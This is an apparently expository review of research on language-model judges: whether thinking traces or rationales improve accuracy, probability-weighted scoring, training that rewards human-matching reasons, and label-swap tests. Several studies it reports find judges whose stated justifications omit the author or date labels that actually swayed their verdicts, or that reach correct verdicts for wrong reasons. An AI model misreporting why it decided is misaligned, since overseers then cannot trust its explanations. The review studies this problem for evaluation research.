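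Direct answers can also score low because the model is badly calibrated, even when it has the ability to answer correctly. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) describes language models whose predictions collapse onto a single label when they must express a multi-step deduction in one token. A small correction to the output, fitted without labelled answers, can show whether ability or calibration is the problem. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* also speculates that writing helps because it spreads the deduction over many tokens and hidden states. If so, some of the gain from a rationale may be available without one.

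### Newer judges that think first

Some recent models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, which allows a more direct test. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran three Qwen3 models in both modes on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The table gives their percentage accuracy without and with thinking.

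| Parameters | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Averaged over the four parts, thinking raised the largest model's accuracy by 10.5 points. The gap between thinking and not thinking was larger on Reasoning than on Chat Hard at every model size, as we would expect from the argument, although Jayarao and colleagues say it was largest on Chat Hard. On Safety, a written rubric helped more than thinking did. The largest model reached 95.3% with a rubric and no thinking, against 87.7% with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that judging safety means applying a specific policy, which the rubric spells out.

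They also tested whether the largest model would keep its verdict after irrelevant changes, such as swapping the order of the answers or adding a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them. On average, it did so about 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge could consistently pick the worse answer.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two more benchmarks. As before, thinking helped most in maths and coding. In safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the individual cases examined, thinking added nothing if the better answer was obvious, and did harm if the judge started to weigh irrelevant considerations. Larger models had less to gain because their direct verdicts were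 already more accurate.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network to select the pairs on which the judge should think. On data similar to the network's training data, the judge was as accurate as when it thought every time, and often more accurate, while using roughly half the computation. So for many pairs, the trace did not make the verdict more accurate.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the rationales from judges that normally wrote them. Their test has 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, and a single capable model wrote all six in the hard version. The judges compare every pair of answers to a question in both orders, and the main measure is how often their verdict on a pair changes when the order is swapped.

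On the easy comparisons, most judges became less consistent without a rationale. On the hard ones, the effect varied by judge. Inconsistency rose by 52% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while DeepSeek-V3 and a few other strong models held steady or improved. Across the 13 judges, inconsistency correlated strongly with error rates on a labelled benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.89), so consistency is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy when comparing judges. It is less certain that a change in one judge's consistency reflects an equal change in its accuracy.

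In another experiment, Feng and colleagues had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to all the answers, and inconsistency fell by 16%. They think that judges otherwise shift their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, and that a fixed rubric prevents this. If so, writing can help even when the text doesn't check any particular answer.

Leaderboards are less informative because the models differ in size and training. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that generative reward models do not consistently beat scalar ones. In its comparison, a 70-billion-parameter scalar model had the best RewardBench score, 95.1, but trailed reasoning-focused models on two other benchmarks. Small reasoning models did worse than even the weaker scalar models.

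### What a spread of scores contains

The comparisons so far use the verdict that the judge writes. Before writing a score, a judge assigns a probability to every possible score, and the usual practice is to keep only the most likely one. Someone with access to the probabilities can use them to calculate the mean score instead.

Suppose a judge scores two answers without writing an explanation. For answer A, it gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to a score of 4 and 0.3 to a score of 5. For answer B, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The most likely score is 4 for both, so the answers tie, but the means of 4.1 and 3.9 show a slight preference for A. If the judge instead first writes "clear, but misses one detail" about each answer and then gives 4 a probability close to 1, both means are about 4.0 and no longer show that preference.

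Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found this kind of narrowing in practice. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time from 1 to 9, the average standard deviation of its scores was about 0.8 points without a rationale and 0.3 with one. They call the effect sharpening and attribute it to the judge following one line of reasoning, which discards its initial uncertainty.

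The table gives accuracy in per cent when four judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time.

| Judge | Most likely score, with rationale | Most likely score, without | Mean score, with rationale | Mean score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

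For every judge, the mean without a rationale gave the best result. Wang and colleagues also had the judges score both answers in one prompt, and repeated everything on a second benchmark, MT-Bench. The mean without a rationale won in 30 of the 40 combinations of judge, scoring format and test set. These included all eight combinations on the Reasoning part of RewardBench, where the argument for writing a rationale first should be strongest.

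Ties explain much of the mean's advantage. Without rationales, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B's tied on 35%. Within these ties, the mean was right 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. But sharpening can't be the whole explanation, because removing the rationale improved accuracy by 1.4 points on average even with the most likely score, which doesn't depend on the spread.

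Other work supports the general point about probabilities. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two answers with the same most likely score can have different means. The mean still loses some information, since a 4 given with certainty and an even split between 3 and 5 both average 4. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) similarly argues that a sampled yes-or-no verdict keeps one bit of the judge's probability and so produces many ties. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested several judges and found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually did better than single decoded scores.

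### Recovering the spread by averaging

Averaging scores over several rationales can recover information that is lost with a single rationale. Suppose the judge in the example commits fully to one score after each rationale, and 20% of its rationales for answer A lead to a 3, 50% to a 4 and 30% to a 5. The average over many runs is again 4.1. Wang and colleagues used only one rationale per judgment, generated by always taking the most likely next token, so their results don't show how well a judge would do with scores averaged over several rationales.

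Averaging takes many runs, though. In the example, the score for either answer has a standard deviation of 0.7 across runs, so the difference between two averages of K runs has a standard error of 0.7 · √(2/K). It takes about 25 rationales per answer to bring this down to 0.2, the size of the preference. The judge that wrote nothing gave the same information in one pass. The rationales are worth the extra computation only if they also move the average closer to the truth.

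The measured gains from combining judgments are small. When Jayarao and colleagues combined repeated verdicts from the largest Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off, average accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.0%, using three times the compute. Combining different models did somewhat better. Feng and colleagues found that a panel of three weaker judges was 13% less inconsistent than its best member on easy comparisons and 4% less on hard ones. Debates between copies of one model, which produce far more text, usually made the verdicts less consistent.

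### When the gain appears

Some of the disagreement between these results comes from the format of the question. When Wang and colleagues asked judges to name the better of two answers instead of scoring them, rationales helped the three smaller judges on both benchmarks. Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench was 75.4% with a rationale and 33.4% without one. Rationales also helped GPT-4o on MT-Bench, but it did better without them on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers in one step is hard for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of spread. Having the judge score both answers in one prompt removed most of the need for a rationale, perhaps because the two scores serve as an intermediate step.

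In the studies of Qwen3, the model also chose the better of two answers, so the gains are consistent with this pattern. The kind of writing also differs between the studies. Wang and colleagues prompted models from 2024 for a brief explanation, whereas Qwen3's thinking mode produces longer reasoning, which its developers trained it to use on maths and code. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues take their results as evidence that this reasoning skill carries over to judging.

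The argument is therefore strongest for a small or medium-sized judge that has learned to reason and must choose between two answers in maths or code. It is weakest for judges that score answers one at a time and whose probabilities are available. The Qwen3 studies used written verdicts to compare judges with and without thinking, so their ten-point gain might shrink against a non-thinking judge that used the probability-weighted mean score.

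### Why a better score doesn't make the explanation faithful

Even if writing an explanation makes a judge more accurate, the text may not contain the reasons for its verdict, because most of the ways in which writing can help don't require it to. A rubric can keep the judge's standards consistent without mentioning the flaw that decided a particular case. Extra tokens give the model more computation, some of which may happen in hidden states that the words don't describe. Asking for an explanation also changes the prompt, which can shift the scores by itself, as Chiang and Lee found for explanations written after the score.

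Ye and colleagues tested whether rationales contain useful information by giving Con-J's rationales to the untrained version of the model, whose verdicts became more accurate. Rationales from GPT-4o helped about as much as those from the best version of Con-J, although GPT-4o had no access to what happened inside Con-J. A rationale can improve a verdict by pointing out something true about the answers, and any competent reader could write such a rationale.

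An evaluator's scores can become more accurate while its explanations become less faithful. Ye and colleagues compared five versions of Con-J trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs of judgments, using GPT-4o to rate the rationales. As training went on, both the verdicts and the rationales became more accurate, but the rationales agreed less with the verdicts. Ye and colleagues suspect this happened because the training rewarded only the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports higher accuracy from rewarding the rationale as well.

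In one of the paper's examples, the question about the soldiers, Con-J correctly chose 475 metres, but its rationale described the answer of 700 metres as "straightforward and accurate" and did not mention the subtraction error.

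## Right verdicts supported by the wrong reasons

In the question about the soldiers, anyone can do the subtraction and see that Con-J's stated reason was wrong. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the rationale, which received 2 out of 5 for correctness and 1 out of 3 for consistency with the verdict. Most questions that judges face can't be checked by calculation. To check a judge's reasons for preferring one advertisement over another, researchers compare them with the reasons human raters gave for the same choice.

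### Counting the human reasons that a judge finds

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by researchers at Alibaba and two Chinese universities, introduces a measure called Rationale Consistency and a procedure, MetaJudge, for computing it. The human reasons used in the measure come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared two answers to a question and explained their preference. The researchers sampled 250 comparisons from each of four domains and had GPT-5 split every explanation into separate reasons, keeping those that pointed to something specific in the answers and dropping general remarks and repetitions. They checked 93 of the results by hand and used only comparisons with three to seven reasons.

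The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model scores how well each of the judge's reasons matches each human reason, from 0 to 1. A vague remark gets 0 even if it is on the right subject. The procedure then pairs off the two lists to make the total score as high as possible, using each reason at most once. Without that limit, a judge could write "B follows the instructions better" and get credit for every instruction that A broke. With S for the best total and n for the number of human reasons,

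Rationale Consistency = the average of S / n over all comparisons.

This measures recall, the share of human reasons that the judge found. Irrelevant reasons don't lower the score, so the researchers had every judge list the same number of reasons, for example five. Some comparisons have seven human reasons, and a judge that lists five can match at most five of them, for a maximum score of 0.71.

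In one comparison, a user wanted ads for something called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. The human expert preferred answer B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. The expert's explanation contained four reasons:

| The expert's reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name Tips | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | missed | missed |
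| A's ads are over 100 characters and B's are not | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |

The score is 0/4 = 0 for o3-mini and 3/4 = 0.75 for o3. Among other things, o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for labelling its ads "Under 100 Characters". The label concerns the length limit, but o3-mini relied on B's claim and didn't count the characters. A's first ad has 119 characters, including hashtags.

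A judge can miss a human reason without making a mistake, though. The user didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words, and A's four ads total about 65 words. A judge that took the limit to mean words would lose credit for the third reason.

### Nineteen models with similar verdicts

Even the best of the 19 language models tested, most of them released in 2025, found only about 40% of the human reasons. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly higher than GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, although the verdicts of both groups were similarly accurate. The score for o3-mini was almost 50% lower than for o3, again with similar accuracy. The 40% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often two human experts who prefer the same answer give the same reasons.

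*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses "deceptive alignment" to mean only that a judge gave the right label for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to hide different aims, but nothing in the experiments suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

The scores barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of Qwen3 Plus (R² = 0.983). The judges' ranking was also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with reasons from different annotators (rank correlation of 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place. The measure is therefore fairly stable, but it can still give no credit for a valid reason that no annotator wrote down.

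### Why two possible answers make lucky verdicts common

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with a human one on HelpSteer3, and counted the judge's critique as flawed if the two matched poorly. The critique was flawed for 44.24% of correct verdicts from a reward model with 7 billion parameters, 33.62% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last figure may be too low, since Gemini was grading its own critiques.

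The same researchers found almost no correct answers with invalid working when models solved maths problems. They attribute this to the number of possible answers. Someone who makes a mistake solving an equation will rarely get the right number, but a judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time. Suppose a judge can tell which answer is better in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest. It will be right in 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses.

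Some of the flawed critiques may have causes other than guessing. A judge could choose an answer for a good reason but give a different reason in its critique, or it could point out a real fault that the human rater didn't mention.

Models are not very good at spotting flawed critiques unless they can compare them with a human critique. Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of them correctly when it graded them directly and 92% when it compared their main arguments with a human critique. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged 49% and 86% correctly, respectively.

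### What outcome-only training does to the reasons

If a correct verdict earns the same reward whether it was lucky or well-founded, training will reinforce whatever critique came with it. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, outcome-only training lowered a model's Rationale Consistency from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.239 to 0.168 on creative writing. The share of reasons containing praise for one answer but no comparison with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers think the model stopped checking for evidence because easier cues earned nearly the same reward.

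Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied the same problem with a stricter measure. They call a correct verdict spurious if its rationale misses the decisive reasons in a reference rationale. In their illustration, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but only because it has bullet points. Their joint measure is the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the rationale are right:

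joint measure = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts that are spurious).

For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, the joint measure was 74.1% × (1 − 0.400) = 44.5% before training. Outcome-only training raised accuracy to 75.5%, but the spurious share also rose, so the joint measure fell to 75.5% × (1 − 0.469) = 40.1%. The table gives the joint measure in per cent for two model sizes on three benchmarks. Its last column shows results for R-Align, which also rewards the rationale.

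| Model and benchmark | Before training | Outcome-only | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 44.5 | 40.1 | 54.0 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 70.2 | 62.5 | 78.5 |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 41.1 | 35.6 | 48.1 |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 47.8 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 62.4 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 34.1 | 33.5 | 41.4 |

Outcome-only training made the larger model worse on all three benchmarks, but not the smaller one, so the decline is not inevitable.

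The HelpSteer3 rows deserve the most weight because their reference rationales are based on human reviews, which Gemini 3 Pro merged into one text. For the other two benchmarks, Gemini received only the label and wrote a rationale to fit it, with instructions to cite minor differences, such as tone, if it found no important ones. Gemini also graded all the judges against the reference rationales, and its own verdicts had the lowest spurious share on every benchmark, between 1.6% and 5.6%. In a check on 53 HelpSteer3 cases, its grades agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

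Con-J's rationales, by contrast, became more correct even as they agreed less with its verdicts. Con-J started as a weak judge, so it may have had more to learn from verdicts than the Qwen3 models did. The grading also differed, since GPT-4o scored Con-J's rationales on overall correctness rather than on how many particular human reasons they contained.

Sometimes the rationale was better than the verdict. One question was about code to reverse a list of words and put them in lower case. Con-J wrote that the second answer "accurately meets the question's requirements" but then wrongly chose the first. A mismatch between rationale and verdict can therefore mean that the judge gave a good reason and didn't act on it.

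### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The remedy in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is to multiply a reward for the reasons by a reward for the verdict. The verdict earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward for the reasons is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list:

reward for reasons = (sum of the precision at each matching position) / (number of human reasons).

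Suppose a judge lists five reasons, and the first, second and fourth match three of the expert's four reasons. The precision at those positions is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the reward is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69. If the matches were in the last three positions, the reward would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is zero in both cases.

A 14-billion-parameter model scored 79.1% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, when trained with the product reward, and 70.0% when trained on outcomes alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 82.0% and 75.7%. The gains on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, were 3.1 and 2.2 points. Rationale Consistency reached 0.372 on HelpSteer3 but only 0.253 on creative writing, barely above the 0.239 before training. Training had mostly improved the model's ability to find the kinds of reasons in its training data.

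R-Align uses meta-judging, in which a second model checks the judge's rationale. An output scores 1 if the verdict is correct and the second model finds the decisive reasons in the rationale, and 0 otherwise. On HelpSteer3, the 14-billion-parameter model's verdict accuracy was 76.3%, slightly above the 75.5% from outcome-only training, so most of the improvement in the joint measure of verdict and rationale came from better rationales.

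Wang and colleagues instead give a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and add a fixed bonus if the critique is close enough to the human one, so a verdict that is right by luck still gets most of the reward. Because few datasets include human critiques, they also train a separate model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus when there is none. They keep updating MetaRM during training because a version that wasn't updated became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, the bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the second average as 64.8%, but the seven results it lists average 63.4%.

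A single number for a critique doesn't tell the judge what it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, therefore train a helper model on 12,000 human critiques to write a checklist of the points that a good critique of each pair should cover. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m, u and e for the three counts,

critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

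An explanation that matches three points and leaves out a fourth scores 6/7 = 0.86. If the judge gets the fourth point wrong instead, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. A judge that reaches the correct verdict earns 1 plus a multiple of this score.

EnGRICH also uses the checklist when all of the judge's sampled verdicts on a pair are wrong. These verdicts would all earn the same reward, so the judge would learn nothing from the pair. EnGRICH shows the judge which points it missed, without telling it which answer is better, and has it try again.

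Training used another 48,000 pairs that had only labels. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 69.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 65.9% for outcome-only training, and 70.3% for a 12-billion-parameter model, compared with 67.4%. For the larger model, removing the reward for critiques lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, and removing the second attempts lowered it by 1.0. Removing the reward for critiques also raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%.

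All four groups then used their judges as reward models to train another language model and tested its answers. These are the results in per cent:

| Method | Test of the newly trained model | Outcome-only judge | Judge rewarded for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reward | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Product reward | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Meta-judging, 8B judge | Average of eight benchmarks | 57.6 | 59.7 |
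| Meta-judging, 14B judge | Average of eight benchmarks | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| Bonus for similar critiques | Head-to-head wins, Arena-Hard v2 | 39.4 | 52.3 |
| EnGRICH | IFEval, instruction following | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| EnGRICH | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 19.2 | 21.4 |

Every comparison favours the judge that learned from reasons, though for the product reward on hard prompts the confidence intervals overlap.

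### Whether the judge decides by the reasons it gives

All of these methods reward reasons that resemble the reference ones, so a model could learn to write such reasons while deciding in some other way. For example, a judge might learn that experts often object to missing names and broken length limits. It might list these faults correctly but always choose the answer with more bold type. If B had more bold type, the judge would choose B for the Tips ads and match several of the expert's reasons. Training would then reinforce the whole output, even though the judge didn't use those reasons to decide, which makes them unfaithful despite being correct.

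*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes its method as requiring the reasons to necessitate the verdict. But the formula only multiplies a grade for the reasons by a grade for the verdict, so the result is the same whether or not the reasons led to the verdict. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the model gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. This was an extreme case, because nothing rewarded a correct verdict, but it shows that a model can learn to give human reasons without basing its verdict on them. Rewarding both discourages open contradictions, but the reasons and the verdict could still have separate causes.

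The results of later training partly address this objection. In the R-Align experiments, for example, the language model's reward was +1 or −1 depending on the judge's verdict, and the rationale did not otherwise affect it. If learning to give better reasons had not changed how the judge decided, it is hard to see why its verdicts would have become more useful for training.

Lai and colleagues also compared two judges with nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B (74.1%) and RRM-32B (74.7%). The spurious share was 40% for Qwen3-14B and 59% for RRM-32B. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. Across all the judges they used for training, the joint measure on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained model's performance, compared with 0.37 for accuracy.

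That correlation comes from a small number of judges, including those trained with R-Align, and it doesn't hold in every case. Outcome-only training lowered the 14-billion-parameter judge's joint measure on HelpSteer3, yet a language model trained with the retrained judge did slightly better than one trained with the original (59.4% against 59.1%). The same training slightly raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's joint measure, but the language model trained with that judge did slightly worse (57.6% against 58.1%).

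The gains may depend on the setting. When Li and colleagues reran the earlier methods on their own models and data, the bonus for similar critiques changed average accuracy from 65.9% to 66.3% on the smaller model and from 67.4% to 67.2% on the larger one. The product reward gave 65.9% and 66.6%, a reasonable result given that it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while outcome-only training used all 60,000. Neither method had much effect on later training. IFEval scores were 84.1% for the bonus, 83.6% for the product reward and 83.7% for outcome-only training. EnGRICH's developers reported larger gains in their own experiments, but other researchers have had little time to repeat them.

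Even a large and reliable gain would not show how the reasons helped. A human critique contains much more information about a pair of answers than a label does. To write "A leaves out the name Tips", a model has to detect that the name is missing, and training it to write such sentences may make it better at detecting omissions. It could then use what it detects to reach a verdict directly, without depending on the sentence. The later-training results are therefore evidence that learning from human reasons can improve a judge's verdicts, but not that the reasons written for a particular verdict produced it.

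A judge whose reasons match a human's may also have been influenced by something no rater would mention. For example, a judge that favours B because of a label naming its author could still list all four of the expert's reasons.

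## Influences on the score that the explanation leaves out

A cue is information that someone adds to the input and that should not affect the score. In the comparison of Tips ads, a label crediting B to a professional copywriter would be a cue. If the judge prefers B, a researcher can test whether the label mattered by moving it to A, leaving both texts unchanged, and asking for a new verdict. If the judge now prefers A, the label affected the verdict, and a faithful explanation should mention the label.

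### Origins of the test

Miles Turpin and three co-authors ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Walk the Talk?*, they designed tasks that push a model toward a biased answer and found that its explanations hid the bias.

*Walk the Talk?* gives an example inspired by earlier work. GPT-3.5 had to choose whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the genders but kept the ages and personal traits the same. The model now chose the 54-year-old, this time a woman, 70% of the time. Most of its explanations cited age and skills, and none cited gender.

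In this example, the researchers suspected gender from the start. Atanasova and colleagues instead search for influential words, using a helper model that inserts a word or short phrase into the input until the prediction changes. One input described a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the model had to say whether "A tall person in a suit" followed. It answered that this might or might not be true, because not all men are tall. When the helper changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model answered that the two sentences contradicted each other. Its explanation, "A man is not a tall person," did not mention the colour that had changed its answer.

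The helper tried four insertions at each of four positions, and the researchers also tried random adjectives and adverbs. On three datasets, the search found an unmentioned influence for up to 37%, 52% and 59% of the inputs. An input counted if any attempt succeeded, and Atanasova and colleagues note that more attempts could find more cases, so these figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. Models did about equally well whether or not their explanations could draw on the finished answer.

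### Labels for author and date

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the test to LLM judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations for lay readers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. After the two texts, the prompt gave one invented fact about each, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)." Other invented facts dated a text to 1950 or attributed it to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. The judge output the number of the text it preferred and then a brief reason, so the reason could not have affected the verdict.

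For each pair of labels, the researchers swapped the labels and left the texts in the same order. They then computed

verdict shift = (share of verdicts for the first text) − (the same share after the swap).

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer in 42%, a shift of 30 points. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels out any general preference for the first text. This matters for the stories, where Gemini chose the first one 77% of the time with the newer label and 73% with the older.

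The paper describes the shift as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but the formula gives a net difference. GPT-4o's shift of 30 therefore means that at least 30 of its 100 verdicts depended on the dates. The number could be higher, since 35 verdicts moving towards the newer answer and 5 moving away from it would also give a shift of 30. Small shifts could be due to chance. If four verdicts changed and each was equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

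Author labels had smaller effects on ELI5. With GPT-4o, an expert label had an 18-point advantage over an unknown-source label, and an ordinary-human label had a 7-point advantage. For stories, a human label had an advantage over a language-model label of 16 points with GPT-4o and 22 with Gemini.

The conditions listed in the paper add up to 3,400 justifications. According to the results section, none of them mentioned a label, though the abstract says "almost never". The judges wrote instead about clarity, fluency and completeness. In the ELI5 test with dates, GPT-4o's verdict depended on the labels for at least 30 pairs. It wrote two justifications for each pair, one for each arrangement of the labels, so at least 60 justifications left out something the verdict depended on.

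### Six judges with uneven disclosure

The follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), used the same two datasets with six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It extends the earlier work but doesn't independently confirm it, because three researchers worked on both and several GPT-4o figures are identical. The table shows the results for stories. In each cell, the first number is the shift in percentage points towards the label named at the top, and the second is the percentage of justifications that mentioned the label.

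| Judge | New over old | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0 | 45 / 1.5 | 35 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 / 5 | 25 / 0 | 74 / 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 46 / 5.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdict depended on the dates in at least 71 of the 100 pairs, and it never mentioned them.

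However, the paper's title overstates the ELI5 results. The date appeared in 57% of Qwen's justifications and 46% of Gemma's, and the author's education in 76% and 58%. Qwen still favoured the newer answer by 32 points and Gemma by 37, so mentioning the date did not remove its influence, though it could have alerted a reader. Across all judges and labels, the label appeared in 10% of justifications on ELI5, where the average size of the shift was 18 points, and in 2% on stories, where it was 23 points. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on hidden shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended.

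These percentages don't show whether the evaluators mentioned the date when it affected their verdicts. Qwen mentioned the date in 57% of ELI5 justifications, and its shift was 32 points. Those mentions could cover every verdict that depended on the date, or they could mostly accompany verdicts that would have been the same anyway. Finding out would require a separate count of mentions for the pairs whose verdict changes when the labels are swapped.

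On ELI5, Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its justifications and Gemma in 25%, yet their shifts were −3 and 0 points. They may have cited a reason that had no effect, or mentioned ethnicity only to set it aside. The label may also have changed verdicts in both directions, so that the changes cancelled out. The standard in *The Silent Judge* is small shifts and frequent acknowledgement, but a judge that gives a label as its reason when the label had no effect is misreporting. *The Judge Who Never Admits* has a better standard, under which a faithful judge either ignores a label or attributes the change in its verdict to it. For gender, shifts ranged from about −6 to 4 points and no justification mentioned the label. A faithful judge would also not mention gender if it had no effect.

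### Labels on equally good summaries

Tapwal and colleagues examined whether labels change explanations as well as verdicts. They tested five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries, so neither was likely to be much better. Two people who each checked 100 comparisons called 94 and 92 of them ties. Each judge worked under five conditions:

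| Condition | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| True | Summary 1 labelled as a language model's, summary 2 as the work of an older method |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge with no information |
| Reveal-after | The flipped labels first, then the true ones |

When a language model had written both summaries, the "true" label on the second one was actually false.

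Tapwal and colleagues distinguish outcome anchoring, in which a label moves the verdict towards the option it favours, from rationale anchoring, in which a label changes the explanation. Rationale anchoring can happen even if the verdict stays the same. For example, a judge might start to praise a summary's fluency once it has the language-model label but not mention the label, so a search for mentions would miss the effect.

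To measure changes in the explanation, the researchers turned each explanation into a vector and compared the blind and labelled versions, using only cases with the same verdict:

explanation drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2.

The average drift was between 0.75 and 0.81 for every judge. These values are suspiciously high, because a drift of 0.5 already means a cosine similarity of zero, roughly what one would expect from unrelated texts, and these were two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. A second measure, with a maximum of 1, was based on whether the explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label than to one of the other label. It was about 0.43 for Mistral and at most 0.10 for three of the other judges.

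Showing labels clearly affected the verdicts, but it is unclear how the judges interpreted the labels. In the reveal-after condition, judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts once they saw the true labels. Gemma preferred summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 comparisons without labels, in all 1,000 with the true labels and in 800 with the flipped ones. If it had simply favoured the language-model label, the count should have fallen below 540 when the labels were flipped. The main text describes the flipped result as almost no anchoring, because verdicts did not move towards the label, while the appendix calls it strong anchoring.

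As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues propose Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting supporting passages for each note, and gives no verdict. It cannot change the notes afterwards, and it uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion. The totals determine the ranking. With this protocol, Gemma declared 937 ties without labels and 925 with the true ones, and the five judges revised only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the labels were revealed. Naming the criteria without fixing the notes did not have this effect, as Gemma's ties fell from 840 without labels to 215 with them.

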